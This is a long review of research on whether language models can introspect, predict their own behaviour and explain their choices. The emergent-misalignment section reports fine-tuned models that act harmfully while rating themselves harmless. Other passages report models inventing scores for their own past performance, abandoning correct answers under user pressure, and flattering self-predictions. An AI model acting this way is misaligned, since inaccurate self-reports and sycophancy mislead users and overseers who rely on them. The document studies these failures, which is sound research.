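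Researchers could reduce the problem by adjusting the reward for delegating until each model delegates about half the questions. They could then compare how well the models choose which questions to delegate, with less interference from how often they delegate.

Asking the models why they delegated would not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes added explanations that included invented scores for its performance on the 50 earlier questions. It gave its score as 22, 36 or 64 percent in different replies, and sometimes adjusted the number to fit the decision it was about to make.

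### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's second game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer to a question. A model might detect that it can answer without having this further ability, just as a person can feel sure of knowing a word without being able to say it.

The model sees a question from the baseline test, with its earlier answer removed. The prompt states that the earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. The model has no memory of the baseline test, so to avoid repeating itself, it has to work out what it would have answered and choose something else.

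Models sometimes change their answers merely because the wording of a prompt has changed. To measure how often this happens, Ackerman used a neutral version in which the prompt states that the earlier answer was lost and asks the model to choose again. The normalized lift compares the two rates of change:

lift = (change rate in game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

Suppose a model changes 30 percent of its answers in the neutral version and 51 percent in the game. The difference is 21 percentage points, and the largest possible difference is 70, because the model kept 70 percent of its answers in the neutral version. The lift is 21 / 70, or 0.30. A model that always avoided its earlier answer would have a lift of 1, and one that ignored the instruction would have a lift of about 0.

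Many models had a lift significantly above zero, and newer and larger ones generally did better. Even the best changed only about half as many answers as they should have.

A model could change more answers without anticipating its own. It might choose at random, pick an implausible option, or somehow make its choices noisier. Ackerman tested for each of these strategies:

- A model that chose at random would do no better than chance on questions it had got wrong at baseline. Nearly all the models did better than chance.
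- A model that picked implausible options would not favor the answer it had ranked second at baseline. In the interim report, four models chose their second-ranked answer in 44 to 73 percent of the cases where they changed, compared with about 33 percent for a random choice among the other three.
- A model that added noise would spread its probabilities more evenly over the options than it had at baseline. Grok 3 and several others did this, so noise might account for some of their success.

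Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all of these checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions. Success in one game did not guarantee success in the other. In the interim report, GPT-4.1 showed the strongest evidence of anticipating its own answers but was worse than GPT-4o at choosing when to delegate.

If these models do anticipate their answers, they probably don't do it the way a person would. Ackerman reasons that someone who can imagine their earlier answer should fail to change it only when they are unsure what it was. Even then, picking one of the four options at random would change the answer 75 percent of the time. All the models changed their answers much less often. They were also more likely to change an answer when they had been uncertain at baseline, whereas a person should find it easiest to avoid an answer they had been sure of.

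This last result is less secure than the others. The interim report, which used fewer models, found the opposite relationship between uncertainty and change. It also found that the best models changed their answers only a quarter as much as they should have, rather than half. Both results may depend heavily on which models the experiment includes.

A first-order explanation also remains possible. The model might treat the word "incorrect" as evidence that the most tempting answer is wrong, and so choose its second-ranked answer without representing what it answered earlier. Researchers could test this by telling the model that someone else's earlier answer was wrong. If it avoided its own top-ranked answer just as often, it would be responding to how tempting the answers look rather than predicting its own behavior.

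Grok 3's replies suggest that a model can have information about its likely answer and fail to use it. When it delegated a factual question, it sometimes added the answer it would have given, which often matched its baseline answer. Yet on the same short-answer questions, it changed its answers no more often in the Second Chance Game than in the neutral version.

### What if a model has only learned which questions are hard?

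Many texts on the internet discuss what language models get wrong, and developers can train a model to be cautious about particular kinds of question. A model might therefore delegate questions about obscure dates because it has learned that models like it often get them wrong. It would not need to check whether it knew the date in question.

Ackerman's controls only partly exclude this possibility. They measure what makes questions hard for people, along with a few visible features, but some questions are easy for people and hard for models. Ackerman replies that models from several companies succeeded, and that they did just as well on obscure factual questions, which developers are unlikely to have prepared them for. These results make special training a less likely explanation, but the models could still be relying on a general sense, learned from text, of which facts are rarely mentioned.

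The models clearly relied to some extent on how difficult a question seemed, and they often misjudged the difficulty. Nearly 30 percent of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better baseline performance. For example, several models tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

If learned difficulty explained all the results, the models could still have accurate and useful self-models, but the results would not be evidence of privileged access. A model's belief that it is bad at dates could also persist after further training made it better at them.

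A stricter analysis would control for how often similar models answer each question correctly. If a model still tended to delegate the questions it got wrong, among questions with the same success rate, general knowledge about such models could not explain its choices.

An even better experiment would follow Hampton's trials without an image, which changed what the monkeys knew while keeping the test the same. Researchers could teach each copy of a model a different half of a set of invented facts, then let it delegate questions about any of them. A copy could not work out from its original training text which half it had learned. Park and colleagues similarly used invented facts to test whether models could say what they knew. If a copy delegated the questions about facts it had not learned, this would show that its choices depended on its own knowledge, though it might still have delegated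 them only because no answer came strongly to mind.

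## Predicting one's own behavior better than an observer can

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tested whether language models can predict their own answers, but it did not compare them with an outside observer. A model may predict itself well only because it can predict what most models would say. Researchers test for this by having a second model predict the first model's answers.

Observers sometimes predict a person's behavior better than that person does. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000), cited in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), found that people overestimate how generously they will behave but predict other people's generosity fairly accurately.

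In the usual design, researchers train a target model (M1) and an observer model (M2) on the same examples of M1's behavior, then have both predict what M1 will do in new cases. M2 can use only those examples and its general knowledge, while M1 can also use anything in its own network that bears on what it would do. If M1 predicts its own behavior better than M2 does, it probably has information that M2 lacks.

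M2's predictions could also be less accurate because M2 is a worse model. Researchers can check this by swapping the two models' roles. If each model predicts its own behavior better than the other model predicts it, a difference in general ability cannot explain both results.

### Hypothetical questions

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) used this design with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which newer models have since replaced. They gave a model a prompt, such as text that breaks off after "Near the summits of Mount", and recorded how it continued. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to suppose it had received this prompt and to name the second character of its response. If the model had continued with "Fuji", the right answer was "u". They also asked whether a number in the response would be even, or whether the response would favor the more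 wealth-seeking of two options.

The researchers asked about a property of the response because a model could reproduce the whole response just by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked". They also made the model answer without writing out any reasoning.

At first, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behavior on six kinds of task, and tested it on six other kinds. They trained the observers on the same number and mix of examples.

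After training, Llama predicted its own behavior with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8 percent. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 percent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 percent. GPT-4 also had an advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's advantage was less than one percentage point. More training data would probably not have let GPT-4o predict Llama as well as Llama predicted itself, since GPT-4o hardly improved at predicting Llama after the first 10,000 examples.

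The models also learned about the probabilities of their different answers, which the training examples did not reveal because they contained only the most likely answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. The second character is then "a" 70 percent of the time. On one task of this kind, self-prediction training reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities for Llama from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training an observer reduced it only to 21.3.

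In a further test, Binder and colleagues trained M1, the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself, on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed how it responded to many other prompts. The new training included no hypothetical questions, so a model that had merely memorized facts about itself should have kept predicting its old behavior. On prompts where M1's behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent.

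The ability was narrow. Even after training, GPT-4o could not predict the third word of its response better than always guessing the most common answer would. Models were also poor at predicting the main character's name in a story they would write. The training did not consistently improve other kinds of self-knowledge, such as the ability to coordinate with copies of the same model.

### Does the model just simulate its answer?

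Binder and colleagues suspect that M1 predicts its behavior by simulating itself. When it reads the hypothetical question, it may compute "Fuji" much as it would for the original prompt, then extract the second letter in later layers. The researchers did not test this mechanism directly, but it would explain why M1's predictions followed its changed behavior, and why they failed for stories, where a character's name may depend on many words that the model has not yet written.

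Self-simulation gives M1 privileged access, because M2 has different weights and cannot run the same computation. But M1 can simulate itself without representing anything about itself, just as a person can answer a question about their beliefs about California by thinking about its geography. If M1 ignored the word "you" and gave the answer that came naturally, it would still beat M2. Researchers could test this by asking M1, without further training, how some other model would respond. If M1 gave its own answers again, its advantage would come from predicting that every model answers as it does.

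Later studies have not consistently found an advantage for self-prediction. Zeng and colleagues asked models whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. Adding a short piece of misleading text to one arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10, but both models predicted that their answers would stay the same. Training several smaller models on such questions improved their predictions. But a trained Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behavior better than the Llama model could, while another pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with two models of about 8 billion parameters, in which the observer did as well as the model itself.

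These tasks may be harder to simulate because, to predict the effect of an edit, a model has to work out its answers to two versions of a prompt and compare them without giving either. The models were also much smaller than Binder's Llama model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more favorable evidence from explanations. A model's explanation of its own answer helped other models predict its behavior more than an outside model's explanation did, even when the outside model was stronger.

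### Judgments about grammar

Linguists often study grammar by asking native speakers whether a sentence sounds right, on the assumption that people have access to their own knowledge of the language. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether this assumption holds for 21 open language models, none of which had been trained specifically to predict their own behavior.

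A language model's grammatical knowledge is unusually easy to measure, because the model assigns a probability to any string of words. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". They measured a model's direct preference for the first sentence, S₁, over the second, S₂:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible replies, and measured its stated preference:

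stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2")

They averaged the stated preference over both orders of the sentences, in case the model favored whichever came first. Then, for every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, they calculated how closely A's stated preferences correlated with B's direct preferences.

If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match another model's. But some advantage would appear even without introspection, because models trained on similar text have similar probabilities, and every model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues therefore looked for an advantage larger than similarity would predict. Some of their models were nearly identical, differing only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

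The models' stated judgments were mostly correct, so they understood the questions. But the judgments matched the models' own probabilities weakly, with correlations never exceeding 0.25. They matched the probabilities of near twins and other models in the same family about as well, and the correlation with unrelated models was only 0.03 lower. After the researchers controlled for similarity between models, the judgments matched the models' own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

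A sentence's probability may be especially hard to introspect on, because the network computes each word's probability at a different position in the text and never needs to combine them. But Song and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment, where the models only had to choose which of two words better continued a text. Some texts were nonsense or random sequences of words, so the models could not match their own probabilities just by finding the right answer.

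These results count against introspection because the models' stated judgments contained information about language but no detectable extra information about the model making them. The models apparently answer questions about grammar using knowledge that is partly separate from what they use to produce text. The near twins' probabilities were so close to the model's own that it had little room to show an advantage over them. Less similar models from the same family left more room, but the model showed no advantage over them either.

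Song and colleagues point out that Binder's models had learned to predict themselves, and that GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways besides their access to Llama's network. A model nearly identical to Llama might have predicted Llama's answers almost as well as Llama did, which is a good reason to use observers more similar to the model they predict. But such an observer could succeed by running nearly the same computation as Llama, so its success would not show that an observer could have worked out the answers from Llama's inputs and outputs.

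### A model's report of its temperature

The two sides also disagree about what introspection is. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes this as a dispute between a "thin" and a "thicker" definition.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, defend the thin definition of introspection. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. The model may use the same process to understand others. The definition therefore fits theories such as Carruthers's, in which people learn their own beliefs by interpreting themselves.

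It still excludes many self-reports. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the description most likely imitated how human writers talk about their work.

Comșa and Shanahan's example of real introspection concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote an odd sentence about stampeding hordes and answered "high". The temperature influenced the sentence, which in turn influenced the report. They offer this as an illustration rather than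 a measurement, and note that the model was sometimes wrong.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his body temperature helped cause it. But he has not introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

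They then tested four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked each model to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, and then to judge its own temperature. Regardless of the actual setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, so their reports followed the style the experimenters had chosen.

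In a second study, the researchers showed the sentences to other models, which also had to guess the temperature. The model that had written a sentence did no better than the others, and none did better than chance. The reports were therefore unreliable and fail even the thin definition, which requires accuracy. However, the study does not show that an observer can read a model's temperature from its text.

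Temperature is also hard for a language model to detect. The software applies it after the network has finished its calculations, so the network can detect it only through the tokens that the software picks. A model could still have an advantage over an observer, because it computes the probability of each token and could detect that many unlikely ones had appeared. The models in this study did not appear to use that cue.

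### Is the cost-based definition too strict?

Song, Lederman and colleagues propose the stricter definition of introspection that Singh and colleagues cite. The process a model uses to learn about itself must be more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model is introspecting if it can report something that an outsider could learn only through a computationally intensive analysis of its network, but not if the outsider could learn it just as reliably by reading the model's output. The definition takes computation into account because a self-report is most useful when it saves people from having to find the answer another way.

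Taken literally, this definition seems to exclude Binder's self-predictions. An outsider who wants to know the second character of Llama's response can give Llama the original prompt and read the output. This takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question and is far more reliable. Song, Lederman and colleagues count prompting the model as something a third party can do, yet they cite Binder's results as evidence of privileged access. Those results meet the definition only if the outsider is not allowed to run the model.

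The definition also makes introspection depend on the tools that other people have. Suppose somebody invents a cheap scanner that detects people's hunger more reliably than they can themselves. Under an equivalent definition for people, they would no longer know by introspection that they were hungry, even though nothing about them had changed. This suggests that the definition is too strict as an account of what introspection is. It works better as a test of when a self-report is worth having, and its stated purpose is mainly to capture what matters in practice.

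*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea without mentioning how much computation is used. It limits the observer to the model's input and output text, and requires that the model's internal states encode the quantity being reported. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether someone could scan the model or run it on new prompts, so a model could pass by simulating itself. This version is better suited to experiments on whether a report uses private information.

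### Dispositions learned in training

A model may be able to simulate a single answer, but a disposition such as a preference for risk appears only across many answers. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao et al., 2025) tested whether models can describe dispositions acquired through fine-tuning. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to choose gambles over smaller, guaranteed rewards, using examples that never described this behavior. When later asked about its predisposition in choosing between lotteries, the model described itself as risk-seeking. In other experiments, models learned to write insecure code, or to play a game that required getting the user to say a particular word.

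Lindsey argues that a model needs privileged access to its own internals to predict its behavior better than an observer can. In their grammar study, Song and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that a model's original training text may already connect insecure code with descriptions of people who write it. Fine-tuning could then make both the code and the description more likely, without the description depending on the behavior.

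To look for the mechanism, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three experiments with other models but limited the fine-tuning to a very small change in a single layer. The model that learned to gamble described its preference correctly every time, the model that learned to write insecure code did so 85 percent of the time, and the two that learned the word game did so 66 and 56 percent of the time.

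The researchers then replaced the fine-tuning with one fixed vector added to the activations, and the models described themselves correctly about as often. The vectors for gambling and insecure code were almost unrelated, and a vector from one of these experiments had little effect in the other. These results thus showed no sign of a general mechanism by which the models observed their own behavior.

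A single vector might make the concept of risk more prominent in everything the model does. The model would then choose gambles and also say "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. Lindsey's example of the model that says it is thinking about love raises the same problem. Lindsey, however, takes an earlier experiment with a risk vector as evidence that these self-descriptions come partly from an introspective mechanism. To decide between these explanations, researchers could ask the altered model whether people and other AI systems prefer risk. If it said "risk" for all of them, its answer about itself would be poor evidence of self-knowledge.

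### Models that have become harmful

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers can use this effect to test whether a model's self-descriptions stay accurate after a broad change in behavior that nobody trained directly.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. They then tried to reverse the damage by training the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as "harmless" to "harmful".

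Across 15 versions of the models, the self-ratings rose and fell with measured harmfulness (rank correlation of 0.79). On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' average harmfulness was 0.71 after the harmful training, and their average self-rating was 0.62. After the corrective training, their average self-rating fell to 0.14 but their average harmfulness fell only to 0.43, so a user who relied on the self-rating would have thought the models much safer than they were.

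In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad examples and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned system at least 96 percent of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time, yet the worst of their ten responses to each question was harmful on 65, 97 and 92 percent of questions, respectively.

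The model trained on insecure code also had trouble recognizing its own harmful responses. When shown one of its responses next to an alternative, it correctly identified its own 97 percent of the time if that response was harmless, but only 14 percent of the time if that response was harmful.

Weckauff and colleagues point out that even the accurate self-descriptions may not require access to internal states. If fine-tuning teaches a model to act like a malicious character, it can describe itself as malicious because such a character would. This explanation does not easily account for the models that acted maliciously but described themselves as good. The researchers suggest that some training data changes the traits that affect behavior but has little effect on those that affect self-description.

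### Personality questionnaires and behavior

Ordinary assistants also describe themselves consistently. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave language models two questionnaires that psychologists use with people. One measures the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other self-regulation. Post-trained models gave more stable answers than base models, and their traits were related to each other much as they are in people.

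The researchers then tested 12 post-trained models on tasks adapted from psychology. In one, a model decided how many cards to turn over, earning points for good cards and losing them for bad ones. Other tasks measured social bias, the accuracy and consistency of confidence ratings, and sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. In people, traits predict behavior on such tasks. In the models, only about 24 percent of the relationships between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and only 52 percent of those were in the direction that human studies suggest, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The largest Qwen model reached 82 percent.

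Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable. The models then scored much higher on agreeableness on the questionnaire, but they did not reliably become more sycophantic.

This is good evidence against using human questionnaires to predict what a language model will do. It is weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because a model might describe its traits accurately even if they affect its behavior differently than they would a person's. For example, an agreeable model could be polite without giving in to users. Also, human studies compare different people, but part of this analysis compared repeated runs of the same model, and there may have been little real variation between runs for the questionnaire to detect.

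### Is the model describing itself or AI in general?

A more direct test is to ask a model about the same behavior that researchers measure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) did this with 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and nine existing tests of behavior such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules. The sycophancy test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected. The model then predicted these rates. A model that knew itself should be able to identify the subjects in which it gives in most often, even if its predictions were too high or too low overall.

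With only a description of the situation, the models' predictions had almost no relationship to their behavior.

| What the model saw and predicted | Average correlation with its behavior |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation; its own behavior | 0.04 |
| The exact test questions; its own behavior | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions; the behavior of "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but the models did just as well when they made predictions about AI agents in general. Their predictions about themselves also fit other models' behavior (correlation of 0.25) nearly as well as their own (0.27). This suggests that the predictions came from a general understanding of how AI systems behave.

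Such a result would mean little if all models behaved alike, since a model would then have nothing distinctive to know about itself. On some tests, the models did behave nearly alike. But on others, such as a test of bias in decisions about people, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model, and self-predictions still had no clear advantage. When Blandfort and Pawar controlled for the average behavior of the other models, the predictions that used the exact questions still had a small correlation with the model's own behavior (0.12). This could reflect some self-knowledge, or general information that the average did not capture.

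The word "you" did make the answers more flattering. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Epley and Dunning's subjects showed a similar bias. The largest models were not significantly better than the smaller ones at predicting themselves, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

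Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation that also fits Binder's results. A network can compute its response to a single prompt while processing a question about that prompt. But no single computation represents how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, so the model can't determine that rate the same way. Researchers can instead teach a model its own rates by fine-tuning it on records of its behavior. When Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, self-predictions improved for the kinds of behavior in the training data. But the fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly described the models as they were before fine-tuning.

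## Explaining one's own choices

People can often predict what they will choose without knowing why they choose it. The reasons they give are harder to check than their predictions, because an experimenter must first know what caused the choice. Psychologists have dealt with this by controlling the cause, or by asking people to explain choices they never made. Researchers have since adapted both methods to language models.

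### Shoppers and stockings

In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which 52 passersby examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, then said which pair was the best quality and why. The pairs were identical, but people favored those on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* gives the shares, from left to right, as 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked people whether position might have influenced their choice, almost everyone said no.

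In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

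Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause them, not by observing the actual causes, and that an onlooker can do this just as well. To test this, they described the word experiment to non-participants and asked how much each word pair would influence the answers. The non-participants' judgments resembled the students' own reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. The students thus showed no privileged access to the causes of their answers. The theory also implies that people will explain their choices correctly when the real cause is a plausible one.

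Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Some shoppers may also have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish.

A more serious criticism is that the shoppers may have been right to deny that position influenced them. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, suppose that the shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each pair to the one before unless it seemed worse. Because the pairs were identical, the shoppers would have ended up with the rightmost one. They would have chosen by judging quality, as they said, and position would have mattered only because it set the order of the comparisons. Similarly, a person who views four apartments from Monday to Thursday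 and takes the last one is not unconsciously influenced by the day of the viewing. To show that the shoppers misunderstood their own decision, an interviewer would have had to ask whether they had compared the pairs one by one.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that researchers have confused a decision process with its causes, and that introspection concerns only the process. This defense works less well for the word pairs. Students may not be able to introspect on why "Tide" came to mind, but those who say "because I like the box" are still offering a cause, and for many of them it was probably not the main one.

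Later evidence also weakens the claim that observers do just as well. Newell and Shanks cite several studies in which people's own reports predicted their responses better than observers' judgments did. A 2006 replication of the well-known stocking study also had mixed results, which makes its finding less certain.

### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show when an individual's stated reasons for a choice could not be true. They showed 120 volunteers 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the volunteer the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

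Volunteers noticed the swap immediately on only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Including swaps they mentioned in an interview afterwards raised the figure to at most 26 percent. Volunteers with unlimited time to choose noticed more often, but swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones.

Most volunteers then explained the choice they had not made. Some named features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so these features cannot have caused the choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original photograph, such as a smile when the face in front of them was solemn, so the real choice still influenced their explanation. Independent raters found explanations of swapped and ordinary choices equally detailed, emotional and confident.

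The experiment shows that people can sincerely confabulate a reason for a choice, but it doesn't measure how often they do so when nobody tricks them. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of the similarity, in which people also make up their reasons for ordinary choices. The similarity doesn't establish this, because true and false explanations can sound alike and the volunteers had received misleading evidence about what they chose.

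The main criticism of the experiment is that people may notice the swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 64 volunteers, who chose between color photographs or between faces on a computer. On 8 of 30 trials, the computer showed the wrong picture for five seconds before the volunteers had to explain their choice. Pupils widen with surprise, and the volunteers' pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap. After learning about the swaps, volunteers also identified some they had not mentioned at the time.

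Grassi and colleagues conclude that people detect the mismatch but hesitate to report it, perhaps because they think they pressed the wrong key or feel awkward about accusing the experimenter. This makes 13 percent a poor estimate of how many people notice. Still, a wider pupil shows only that the brain registered something unexpected, which may not be enough for the person to know that the picture is wrong. The new experiment also had more swaps and no card trick, so its volunteers probably noticed more easily than those in 2005.

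### People who compare AI responses

Developers train assistants partly on the choices of annotators, who read two responses and pick the better one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next page, told them they had chosen it, and asked for their reasons.

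The annotators reported only 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One annotator had preferred a response that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the annotator praised it for being specific and accurate.

The finding that people missed 91 percent of swaps is open to the same objection as the original experiment. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the annotator wrote that the displayed response was not the one they had chosen. Some explanations fitted the original response better than the displayed one, and 40 percent of the annotators showed some awareness of the swaps during or after the task. Nine of them reported no swaps at the time but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91 percent is therefore an upper limit on how often people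 failed to notice. Forgetting may also explain some of the misses, since the annotators had no personal interest in the texts and could no longer see both.

Wu argues that the distinction matters little for training, because an annotator who notices a wrong record and stays silent leaves it in the data. To measure the effect, Wu reversed some of the annotators' choices and then trained reward models, networks that learn from such choices to score responses. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved after reversing 16 percent of the choices in a small network and 33 percent in a larger one. Reversing 10 percent lowered the networks' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so developers who check only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

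These results do not show that 91 percent of real annotations are unreliable. In ordinary annotation, nobody swaps the response after the click, and the software records the original choice.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu then gave 200 pairs of responses to fifteen language models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have since replaced. For each pair, the model picked the better response and explained why. Wu next told the model, calmly, that it had preferred the other response and asked what made that response stronger. Wu counted the model as accepting the false statement if it didn't correct it and answered as though it were true.

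Nine of the models accepted it in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six in 4.1 to 33 percent. Most of the models therefore appear much better than people at knowing what they chose. But the volunteers in the photograph experiment had to rely on memory, because the experimenter had taken their chosen photograph away, whereas the model's choice was still in the conversation.

A model that can see the transcript can correct the false statement by reading, without any self-knowledge. It only has to find the line that names its choice and compare it with the new message. Another model that never made the choice could do the same. A comparable test for people would let them hold a signed card naming the face they had picked.

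In another version, Wu cut the reasons from the model's first reply, leaving only a label. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement in 51.7 percent of trials, up from 1.5 percent. Acceptance also rose significantly in three other models. It fell in one model, and six still corrected the statement almost every time. Wu concludes that some models detect the false statement by comparing it with their earlier reasoning, while others recheck the two responses.

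However, the shorter reply still named the choice. DeepSeek-R1 could have read the label and corrected the user, but about half the time it went along with the user. It may have treated the user's message as a correction, or accepted it because it no longer had a written argument against it. The result shows that this model relied on its written reasons to resist a false statement, but it does not show whether the network had any other record of the choice.

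Pressure had a much larger effect than false information. When the message stated the model's choice correctly but called the other response much better and asked the model to reconsider, the models typically gave in (a median of 91.4 percent of the time across thirteen models). They could evidently find their earlier choice, so a model's agreement with a user is weak evidence that it has lost track of what it chose.

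### Hiding the earlier answer

Researchers can prevent a model from rereading its earlier answer by removing that answer from the conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3 12B in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice, supposedly from another model, and could change its answer. In half the conditions, the researchers replaced its first answer with "xx".

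The model changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when the first answer was hidden, but only 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice contained no information, the model never changed it. In an easier task, the model usually rejected a wrong answer that the researchers had put in place of its own, so simple copying does not explain the effect of seeing the answer.

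The preference for the visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to a different model. Gemma then changed 33.2 percent of visible answers and 31.3 percent of hidden ones. Gemma therefore treated an answer differently when the prompt attributed it to Gemma. People also tend to favor options they believe they chose. But Gemma could show this bias without any memory of choosing, because the source of the answer was stated in the conversation.

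When its answer is deleted, as in Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the model can only work it out again. By repeating the same calculations, it may recover which option it was inclined to pick, but not the result of a random draw. The software makes that draw after the network has finished its calculations, and the deleted answer was the only record of it.

### Reporting how much each factor counts

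Choice blindness experiments test whether an agent knows what it chose, while *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model knows how it chooses, using preferences that it could not guess from common sense. Earlier experiments had shown that models can describe broad trained dispositions, such as a preference for risk, but in this one the model had to describe its preferences in numbers.

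The researchers invented 100 decision-makers with familiar names, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, including size and ceiling height. A computer drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the decision-maker always preferred the option with the higher score:

score = Σ ωᵢ · oᵢ

Here ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i, and oᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, converted to a common scale.

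Suppose there were only two attributes, with a weight of 60 for size and −40 for ceiling height. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 would score 54 − 32, or 22. A smaller condo with values of 0.6 and 0.1 would score 36 − 4, or 32. This Macbeth would take the smaller condo because of its low ceiling, which few people would guess.

The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The examples never mentioned the weights.
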